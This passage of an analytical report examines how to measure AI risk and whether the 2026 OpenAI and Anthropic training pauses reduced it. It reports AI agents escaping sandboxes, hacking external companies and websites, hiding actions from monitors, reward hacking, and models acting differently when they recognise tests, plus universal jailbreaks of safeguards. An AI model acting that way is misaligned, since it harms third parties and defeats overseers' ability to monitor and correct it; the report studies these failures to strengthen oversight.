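Birch is ten times as dangerous as Alder, but a clean year favours the lower risk over the higher one by only about 1.6 to 1. An outsider who saw only the record would need seven clean years to reach odds of 20 to 1. A tester who staged 200 break-in attempts against Alder's first barrier, perhaps in a day, would expect four to get through. If four did, the odds would favour a 2% failure rate over a 10% one by about 28,000 to 1.

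Suppose a regulator allows 0.1 expected incidents a year. With 1,000 attempts, the barriers together may let through no more than 1 in 500. Alder complies because it lets through 1 in 1,000, but Birch lets through 1 in 100. Next year both companies release a stronger model that makes four times as many attempts, roughly the increase that British government testers saw with GPT-6 Astra. The limit tightens to 1 in 2,000, so Alder no longer complies even though its safeguards are as good as before. It still has an 82% chance of another year without an incident, and its managers might take such a year as proof that nothing had changed.

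The example assumes that the barriers fail independently and that staged attempts resemble real ones. Both assumptions can be badly wrong, but testers can investigate them, for instance by attacking both barriers at once.

### Where the levels stand

METR's task horizon is the best-known measure of capability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, runs each AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve of success against task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025. By May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had reached roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't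 sure they trust it*.

METR has also measured how fast capability is growing inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October with access to internal data, and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

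The UK AI Security Institute tests how well AI models can carry out attacks and how well their safeguards resist misuse. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model the institute tested could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. The institute's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for the model, a single trick that gets around its safeguards on many different requests. The institute's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about ten minutes in the first and more than seven hours in the second.

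Detecting failure depends partly on whether people can tell what a model is doing from the reasoning text it writes. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., OpenAI, 2025) tested whether a monitor that reads this text can predict properties of the model's behaviour. It found that most leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and more so when they reasoned for longer. Developers have also begun to rate the danger from their own models' aims. Anthropic's 2025 pilot sabotage risk report rated the risk of Claude Opus 4 taking harmful actions that lead to a catastrophe as "very low, but not completely negligible".

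Scorecards are meant to measure the companies themselves. A panel of experts graded nine companies on areas such as risk assessment, governance and preparation for catastrophe for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* gives the numerical scores, on a scale where an A+ is 4.3. Researchers based mainly at Stanford publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose.

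| Level | Recent value | Source | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of software task that an AI agent completes half the time | About 16 hours (Mythos Preview, May 2026) | METR, in Faster, Please | Up from 110 minutes in 2025 |
| Pace of improvement at Anthropic | About twice the earlier pace; range 1.3 to 3 times (October 2026) | METR, in Infobae | Up |
| Ability to attack a company network | Completed a 32-step simulation (GPT-5.5, 2026) | UK AI Security Institute, in Transformer | Up |
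| Expert effort to break safeguards | Six hours, for hacking requests (GPT-5.5, 2026) | UK AI Security Institute, in Transformer | Probably up from minutes, but the earlier tests concerned biology |
| Monitorability of reasoning | Fair but imperfect (2025) | Guan and colleagues | Unclear |
| Developer's own rating of misalignment risk | "Very low, but not completely negligible" (Claude Opus 4, 2025) | Anthropic | The wording is too vague to show small changes |
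| AI Safety Index | Best grade C+, or 2.66; three of nine companies fail (July 2026) | Future of Life Institute | Best grade the same as in December 2025 |
| Transparency Index | Average of 40 out of 100 (2025) | Foundation Model Transparency Index | Down from 58 in 2024, partly because the criteria changed |

Capability is clearly rising, but this table can't show whether control is keeping up. Most of the capability entries are in hours or multiples, while most of the control entries are adjectives, letter grades or single trials. The pairs that Campos and colleagues propose need a reliable number on each side. Institutional capacity is even harder to measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that more countries now have AI safety or security institutes, but that the infrastructure for responsible AI is not keeping pace with deployment.

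The two scorecards also measure different things, since how open a company is about its safeguards doesn't establish how strong they are. On preparation for catastrophe, which matters most here, the Future of Life Institute's panel gave no company better than a D+ and gave six of the nine an F. These grades reflect expert judgement about plans, and nobody has yet shown that companies with better grades have fewer serious incidents.

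### What each explanation predicts

The five explanations for a clean record all predict the same count of catastrophes, but they predict different levels.

| Explanation | Dangerous capability | Safeguards | Near misses | Audit findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The measures worked | High | Strong, and improving at least as fast as capability | Attempts continue, but the intended barriers stop them early | Skilled testers rarely get through |
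| The danger was postponed | High, but restricted for now | Not yet ready for wider access | Few now, more as access spreads | A long list of known faults that nobody has fixed |
| The danger was small | Low, or of little practical use to attackers | Make little difference | Rare, even where safeguards are missing | Testers get through but can do little harm |
| Luck held | High | Weak | Several, ended by chance or by an attacker's limited aims | Testers get through easily and could do great harm |
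| Harm went unrecorded | Any level | Uneven, with poor monitoring | Few on record | A thorough search of old logs finds harm that nobody reported |

No single column distinguishes all the explanations. Weak safeguards, for example, fit a small danger and a lucky escape equally well, and only measuring capability can separate the two. While access is restricted, delay can look like success for some time. The trend should show the difference, because if the measures are working, the list of unfixed faults gets shorter before access widens.

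The levels from the Mythos episode fit some of these rows better than others. The model became much better at writing exploits, which is evidence against the danger being small. Anthropic's ledger lists very few repairs, and even allowing for those it missed, that looks more like delay than success. Neither inference depends on knowing whether a catastrophe nearly happened in the spring.

All of this is only as good as the measurements, and there are several ways for them to go wrong.

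### Safety scores that follow general capability

Scores on a safety test can improve for reasons unrelated to safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) calculated a capability score for each of 26 chat models from its results on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score is a weighted combination of those results, with the weights chosen by principal component analysis to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which was 71%. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their rankings on safety tests. The table gives some of the correlations, with every test scored so that higher means safer.

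| What the test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving conversational answers that people like (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

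Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first three safety tests were at least as closely correlated with capability as most capability tests were with each other. Around half of the safety tests in the study were strongly correlated with capability. A developer could train a larger model, do no safety work and truthfully report higher scores on these tests. As the last two rows show, the larger model would probably also give more flattering answers and more accurate information about weapons.

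The choice of formula alone can determine what a test measures. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, to check whether someone's confidence is justified. Lower scores are better. If a model states confidence C and is right a share a of the time at that confidence, its score is the average of (a − C)² plus the average of a(1 − a). The first part measures misplaced confidence, but the second depends only on accuracy. A model that always claims to be 60% sure and is right 60% of the time scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that always claims to be 99% sure and is right 90% of the time scores 0.008 + 0.09, or about 0.10, so the overconfident model gets the better score. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, compared with 20.1% for a measure based on the first part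 alone.

A property can still matter when the correlation is high. People are better off if larger models repeat fewer myths, whatever caused the improvement. But the score isn't evidence that safety work succeeded if the improvement would have come anyway. Ren and colleagues also caution that a low correlation doesn't make a test good, since a test that measured nothing would have one too. Their figures come from models that are now more than two years old, which is why they advise researchers to keep recalculating them.

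Some of the same researchers followed their own advice in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which separates honesty from accuracy. They asked a model a factual question neutrally to learn what it believed, then pressured it to answer differently and checked whether it contradicted that belief. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so a test of accuracy alone would have shown progress without any gain in honesty.

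### Tests at their ceiling

For a time, the main argument for releasing a model was that it was too weak to do anything terrible. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how that argument started to fail as models reached the top of the tests that supported it. Lab-Bench, a set of biology laboratory tasks, came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% at correcting errors in experimental instructions, close to the 79% of human experts. A model with a full score on a test may still be harmless, but developers can no longer use that test to rule out danger.

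Tests become imprecise before they become useless, as models begin to solve their hardest tasks. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Opus had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limits of its abilities. When METR added Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The most important capability level in the table therefore became hard to measure when it was most worrying.

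Harder tasks would help until models solve those as well. METR is also trying a measure with no fixed top, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It compares how much money an AI agent and a human expert each need to achieve the same improvement, and finds the break-even budget, at which they are equally good value. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Six models had break-even budgets between $0 and $3,300, and the two best made training only about 1% and 1.5% faster. Progress on this scale can continue for a long time, although results from one contest are weak evidence about other work.

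A precise benchmark can still be a poor guide to real-world performance. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. On real work at OpenAI, the models succeeded 80% of the time at tasks of about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. At Google, the equivalent figure was about nine minutes. Forecasts based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

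Part of that gap was predictable. METR times people who are new to a task, while company staff already know their own code and work much faster. METR also says its tasks are cleaner than real jobs. But Naam says these differences were thought to explain a factor of ten at most, and OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks implied. This matters for anyone using METR's horizon to predict when AI will automate research. The gap is less reassuring about hacking, where a task often has a clear end, such as getting into a server, and so resembles a benchmark more than most office work does.

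### Indicators that become targets

People who are rewarded for a number tend to find the easiest way to improve it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, and AI models do something similar. METR has to check its runs for "reward hacks", in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task, and several people review the suspicious runs before METR publishes a result.

Companies can also move the threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Safety Index's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified levels of danger. Stelling and colleagues found several companies measuring their risk relative to competitors, which would let the whole industry become more dangerous without any company breaching its own policy. A company may have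 good reason to revise a threshold it set before it understood the danger. Stelling and colleagues want companies to publish each change with its justification, because outsiders otherwise can't tell whether a company has corrected its threshold or backed away from its commitment.

Scorecards encourage the same behaviour. A company can raise its grade for sharing information by publishing a document, which has some value but may not change its models. Organisers can respond by changing the criteria, but then they can no longer compare results across years. The Safety Index also changed its coverage, from eight companies in December 2025 (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*) to nine the next summer. A sensible compromise is to keep a few measures fixed to track the trend and change the others often enough that companies cannot prepare for them.

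In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because the employees had given them little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models to rate how likely each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, was to be a test. Shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

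Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, looked for such an effect. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction or hiding information. Its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but it also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it was probably in a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers altered its reasoning to strengthen that belief, and more common when they removed the belief. The researchers could not rule out that evaluation awareness caused part of the drop.

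Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it suspected a test in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor, according to its system card, Anthropic's published safety report on the model. This is a lower limit on awareness, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Anthropic's researchers therefore also suppressed the internal patterns associated with that suspicion, and misbehaviour increased in some of the tests.

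Testers have a chance of catching a deceptive model if it sometimes fails to recognise a test. Suppose it recognises nine tests in ten and misbehaves in a tenth of the others. It will pass any single test 99% of the time, but it has only about a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row. This calculation fails if the tests share a giveaway, such as an implausibly convenient opportunity to steal. A model that recognises the giveaway will pass all 300, so varying the tests matters more than running more of them.

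### Four ways apparent safety can mislead

Evaluation awareness is part of a wider difficulty that Karnofsky divided into four problems in his Cold Takes essay. He named the first after Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times while officials were catching his rivals using drugs. More than five years after his last win, investigators concluded that he had doped throughout his career. Likewise, if testers catch a model deceiving them less often, it may have become more honest or better at lying. Karnofsky adds that it may instead have learned to deceive only when it won't get caught. Such a model could be useful as long as people audit it often and unpredictably.

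AI systems might behave well while humans can still modify them or shut them down, and differently when humans can't. Even a model that is perfectly honest under audit could behave this way, because every audit takes place while humans are still in charge.

Karnofsky compared the third problem to testing medicine on laboratory mice. When he wrote, hardly any AI system could deceive its supervisors well enough to be worth studying. This problem has eased, as he expected, because the agents of 2026 can get around restrictions by themselves. He worried that by the time there were systems worth studying, companies would be copying them by the million, leaving little time to learn from them.

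Last, Karnofsky compares dealing with AI systems far more capable than people to first contact with extraterrestrials. Methods that keep human-level systems honest might fail on much stronger ones without any visible sign. He isn't confident either way.

A good test result therefore has much the same possible explanations as a year without disasters. The model may be safe, it may not yet be able to do the harm, or it may be waiting for a better opportunity. It may also have happened to get easy questions, or have misbehaved without the testers noticing. Counting failed tests instead of disasters leaves the same ambiguity on a smaller scale. But testers can repeat an experiment and change one thing at a time, which they can't do with real-world events.

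### Checking the indicators

Testers can keep some questions secret so that developers can't train models on them. METR forbids companies that host the models it tests from keeping its private tasks. Secrecy prevents memorisation, but a model may still detect that an unfamiliar question is artificial. To address this, testers need to use material that closely resembles real use and measure how often models can distinguish the two.

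Evaluators can also assume that the model is hostile and test the safeguards instead. In a control evaluation, a team plays the part of a hostile AI and tries to get harmful actions past the monitors. According to Transformer, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which develops these tests, compares the approach to that of banks, which expect a few tellers to be dishonest and make stealing difficult for all of them. The result doesn't depend on whether the model is honest or recognises tests, provided the team attacks at least as well as the model could. That condition gets harder to meet as models become more capable than their testers.

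Outside evaluators reduce the temptation to report good news, but only if they have enough access. After the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak in GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. The institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's word. Anthropic gave METR far better access, but it had the right to remove confidential information and took out most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic said publishing it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers then have to rely on METR's judgement.

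Access still made a difference, because outsiders had been following only public models. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at those models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed. That argument no longer worked once Anthropic's unreleased models were included.

White-box checks examine what happens inside a model instead of only what it says. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) suggests a way to test them. Researchers would train some models to follow instructions and others to follow them only when somebody is watching. Inspectors would then get perhaps 100 models, an unknown number of them deceptive, and would have to sort them using only cases in which all the models behave identically. If the inspectors fail, their checks shouldn't reassure anybody about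 a real model. If they succeed, they have evidence that behaviour can't provide, but deception that researchers trained on purpose may look different inside a model from deception that arose by accident.

Auditors can also retest old models with new methods. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a mathematical model of a race between AI systems that cooperate with human oversight and systems that undermine it. In its simulations, observed misbehaviour usually rises along with actual misbehaviour, but every safe trajectory has a dangerous one that looks almost the same. EleutherAI recommends preserving old models and the settings in which companies used them, so that later auditors can measure what earlier ones missed. If the original audit of a model found 20 kinds of misbehaviour and a better audit two years later finds 50, the original caught at most 40% of the kinds present, and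 clean audits of other models from that time deserve less trust.

EleutherAI found in Anthropic's published reports that newer audits reveal more misbehaviour in the same model. If later audits stopped finding anything new, that would suggest the count was nearly complete, though it could also mean that auditing had stopped improving.

The most convincing check on an indicator is whether it predicts what happens next. Suppose that testers rate 40 models before release, half of them good and half bad, and publish the ratings. Over the next year, ten of the bad models and two of the good ones are involved in a serious near miss. A bad rating was then 2.3 times as common among models with a near miss as among those without one (10 of 12 against 10 of 28), and a good rating was about a quarter as common. A regulator could use these likelihood ratios to revise its estimate for the next model.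 The ratings have to come first because it is easy to find a measure that fits accidents that have already happened.

Forty models is a small sample, and they would have to be used in similar enough ways for the comparison to be fair. The near misses would also have to be related to the disasters at issue. A test that predicts which agents break out of a restricted environment may help predict loss of control, as rock falls predicted deaths in American mines, but a test that predicts which chatbots invent refund policies probably would not.

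## Whether the AI development pauses of 2026 lowered risk or moved it

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed some of their own work five times in the second half of 2026 over safety concerns. In 2023, an open letter had called for a six-month halt to the largest training runs, and people had argued since then about whether a pause would lower the risk from AI or only delay it. The 2026 pauses were short and each company designed its own, but they provide some real cases for that debate.

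### The case for delay

Supporters of a pause think good protection takes longer to build than a stronger model. Securing a company's computers against a foreign government could take years, and nobody knows how long it will take to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Some supporters therefore proposed in 2023 that the whole world stop making AI more capable until researchers could show that one more step carried a negligible risk of catastrophe. Developers would then take that step and stop again, and the process might last decades.

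Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a pause in 2023 would have wasted the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He believes researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and argues that if they spent an extra year or two on alignment before models become critically dangerous, they could greatly reduce the risk.

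In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposed a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He asked instead for laws that would slow development. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as he could without losing the lead.

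### The case against it

Opponents answer that safety researchers learn by testing their ideas on real systems, and that a pause would leave them with only old systems to study. Before 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose language models to study, and opponents say most of the theories from that period have proved to be of little use.

Amodei accepts this objection for 2023. The remaining dispute is whether present models resemble dangerous future ones closely enough to be worth a year of study. They probably do for problems that have already appeared, such as agents getting around restrictions, but less so for the problems of systems that people could no longer supervise at all.

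Another objection is that chips keep improving during a pause unless it covers them too, so developers have much more computing power when it ends. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows 16-fold over a ten-year pause. Developers could then make several years' progress in a few months, with little time to notice and correct mistakes. A pause in some countries would also give the others time to catch up, and the researchers who care least about safety would be the most likely to move there.

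Some opponents worry more that a pause would never end. Germany suspended some nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the suspension became part of a permanent exit from nuclear power. A rule that developers must prove a model is not hiding its intentions before resuming work could also make a pause permanent, because nobody knows how to prove that.

Both sides can say in advance what they expect to see.

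| What to look at | If delay lowers risk | If delay moves or raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards at the restart | Testers find them much harder to defeat | About as weak as before |
| Pace after the restart | No faster than before | A burst that makes up the lost time |
| Safety research | Findings about current models change how developers train the next one | Researchers run short of useful experiments until they get a stronger model |
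| Competitors | Others adopt similar limits | Less careful developers take the lead |
| Later failures | Rarer, or caught sooner | The same kinds recur as often |

The pauses of 2026 were far too short to test some of these predictions. At the rate given above, the same money buys only about 3% more computing power after six weeks. One developer's supply can grow faster, but even if it quadruples every year, as in Gan's scenario, it grows by only 17% in six weeks. Neither increase would produce much of a jump.

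### Five pauses and their dates

The dates of the two summer pauses come from the companies' own 2026 posts, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The table includes two stages of training: pretraining, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data, and reinforcement learning, a later stage in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

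| Pause | Dates in 2026 | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first halt | Two weeks, announced on 18 August; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | Reinforcement learning on models that it meant to release |
| Anthropic's suspension | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August | Higher-risk training environments and outside cybersecurity tests |
| OpenAI's second halt | 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models |
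| GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported on 28 September | A public release planned for October |
| Anthropic's delay | November to January, or longer | Pretraining of its next model |

Each account of a pause is like a doctor's case report, which describes one patient without a comparison group. It can't establish that the pause lowered risk, but it can still be informative if it records what changed before the restart, who checked the change, and whether a similar failure followed.

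### OpenAI's two halts

The first halt followed the attack on Hugging Face. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had shifted resources towards safety. METR investigated how the agents had behaved in July, not whether OpenAI's repairs would hold. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published in October.

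On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. If agents had been escaping about once a month before the August halt, this incident is good evidence that the August repairs did not greatly reduce the rate, but only weak evidence against a modest reduction. The chance of at least one escape in 23 days was 54% if the repairs did nothing, 32% if they halved the rate, and 6% if they cut it to one a year. An escape was therefore about nine times as likely with no improvement as with a cut to one a year, but only 1.7 times as likely as with a halved rate.

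Even the stronger of those conclusions could be wrong. OpenAI had just resumed its largest run, so its agents may have had many more opportunities to escape than in an ordinary month. OpenAI was also watching more closely, so it would probably have caught escapes it used to miss.

According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July used stolen credentials and an unknown flaw in that company's servers. In September the fault was in OpenAI's own settings. OpenAI dates its second halt from the day of the incident, whereas in July it needed a week to trace the attack to its agents. Detection seems to have improved by September, even if containment had not improved enough.

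News reports gave another reason for the second halt. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, from the Norwegian news agency NTB, reports that OpenAI decided on the halt a few hours after disclosing, on Friday 25 September, that its agents had acted unexpectedly on US government websites. The incidents took place during the summer, and any that happened before the August restart are evidence about the old safeguards, even though they were disclosed after it.

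Much more is known about what changed before the second restart. OpenAI had tasked teams of AI agents with breaking out of its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's own services, which they used to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of the repairs, which included software patches, tighter network restrictions and better systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. OpenAI also barred internet access. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, so the repair also protects many people with no connection to OpenAI.

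This is the best evidence from any of the pauses that some risk was avoided and not just postponed. The agents demonstrated particular ways out, and OpenAI closed them. But OpenAI judged its own work, and the condition it had set beforehand for resuming was its own confidence in its additional safeguards. It reported only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors, so routes that are harder to exploit or easier to detect may remain.

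KTVU's list of AI incidents, published on 30 November, has none after 28 September. Companies don't disclose every escape at once. If they did, 60 days without a reported escape after the restart would be about six times as likely at a rate of one escape a year as at one a month. Google reported in September that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May. With the same four-month delay, a similar failure in October might not become public until February.

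### Anthropic's suspension and the shelved model

Anthropic's summer pause had a clearer rule for ending. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that it lasted several weeks and followed the incidents the company had disclosed in late July. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that about 150 product engineers moved to teams working on security, reliability and privacy, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old work.

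A rule like this makes the return to ordinary work depend on a result, but outsiders need to know the criteria and the scores to judge whether it was strict. METR already had staff inside Anthropic, but they were there to measure the pace of improvement. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company agreed to let METR evaluate its safety practices in October, but that was too late for the summer restart.

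It is hard to say whether a similar failure recurred. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, but it counts as a recurrence only if it happened after the suspension. Staff had found the first three by reviewing 141,000 past test runs, so the fourth may be another old failure that was only found later.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model. KTVU reports that the company's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had done worse on safety tests. The decision therefore came from a measurement, and OpenAI could use the same measurement to set the condition for release by requiring a later version to stay within its instructions at least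 as reliably as GPT-6 Astra. While GPT-6.1 stays unreleased, the absence of harm from public use is no evidence that it is safe, because the public is not using it. The company's own staff and computers can still be exposed to it.

### How far six weeks moves the danger

Anthropic's latest delay, of six weeks, did not follow an incident. Amodei said the company wanted to improve alignment and better protect its next model from theft before starting pretraining. He called the delay very substantial in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

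Lifland's group ran the delay through its model of AI progress and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues while pretraining waits, so Anthropic will start the run with better methods than it would have had in November. Amodei concedes that smaller-scale research will make up part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), but he expects it to make up much less than Lifland's model implies.

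Another rule that Anthropic adopted at the same time may delay the danger more. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable. The delays accumulate because each model helps build the next. Lifland estimates that this wait, if adopted throughout the period of rapid AI progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay them by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. These estimates are medians of wide distributions, from a forecasting model that nobody has been able to test against events of this kind.

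If Lifland is roughly right about the six weeks, the delay postpones almost nothing, and its value depends almost entirely on what Anthropic does with the time. UA.News reports that the company has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, moved the training of sensitive models to isolated computers, and transferred dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, with more than 100 people to follow. The number of vulnerabilities fixed doesn't show how hard it now is to steal a model. Tests in which outside experts try to steal one before and after the security work would be much better evidence.

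Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day that pretraining begins. The critic still believes that Anthropic moved something, because it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus of 26 October, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. The more serious complaint is that Anthropic alone decides whether its progress by January is satisfactory enough to end the delay.

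### Why an exit condition is better than a date

A company can keep a promise to pause until 15 January without making anything safer. On 16 January, outsiders know that time has passed, but they must again wait to see whether something goes wrong.

Suppose that the company instead promises to restart when agents trying to break out of its test environment succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts. 299 attempts without an escape would show this at 95% confidence. If one agent gets out, the company has to repair the fault and begin a new series. Outsiders can check whether it kept its promise, and if it did, they have learned something about the danger before any disaster. The company has to set the condition before it sees the results, since a company under commercial pressure will otherwise be tempted to decide that whatever it has achieved is enough.

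It also has to measure the right thing. Exame reports that on 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a common ceiling for capability and on what they must demonstrate before they exceed it. They might have to demonstrate, for example, a new way to monitor models that doesn't depend on reading their reasoning. The ceiling could be based on how well a model predicts the next token of a text. The score is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a lower score is better.

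On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 represents the same uncertainty as a choice among about 2.7 equally likely tokens. Pachocki thinks that new capabilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, which is close to a choice between two. He doesn't know what those capabilities would be, and he is not proposing that range as the ceiling.

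The measure is precise and hard to dispute, but it would make a poor ceiling by itself. Companies use different data, so their scores are not comparable. Later training can also make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining score, so a company could stay below the ceiling while its agents became better at breaking into servers. Pachocki's essay therefore calls for several measures and common standards for evaluating them.

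Amodei wants the law to block models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block models but doubts that thresholds are the best way to set the pace. He thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputed judgement calls, and he prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. An inspector could probably check a cap more easily than a claim about safety. But a cap has the same weakness as a date, because a company can comply with it without improving its safeguards. A cap and a safety condition would work better together, with the cap in force until the company meets the condition.

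The fear that a pause will never end applies especially to pauses with a condition for restarting, since a company might never meet it. A condition that covers only the next step, such as training a model of a stated size, is easier to meet than one that requires proof that AI is safe in general. Setting a date to review the condition would also help, provided that development does not restart automatically on that date.

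### One company's pause and everyone's

In all five cases, a single company made a decision about its own work while its rivals carried on. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second halt. Eleven days is also too short to find out whether a careful company loses its place to a careless one, given Amodei's estimate that the American lead over Chinese developers is no more than six to twelve months in most cases.

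A coordinated pause would ease some of that worry, because companies' main competitors would have stopped too. It would also bring problems that no company has yet faced, such as detecting secret training and agreeing on when to end the pause. If it lasted for years, the argument about accumulated hardware would become serious. A good result from one company's short pause and the September incident are therefore both weak evidence about whether a long international pause would succeed.

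Both companies now say they want shared limits. On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities, UA.News reports. Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government help. In a modest trial, two developers could adopt the same exit condition and let the same outside evaluator test both. Their results would be comparable, and neither company would be the only judge of whether it was ready to restart.
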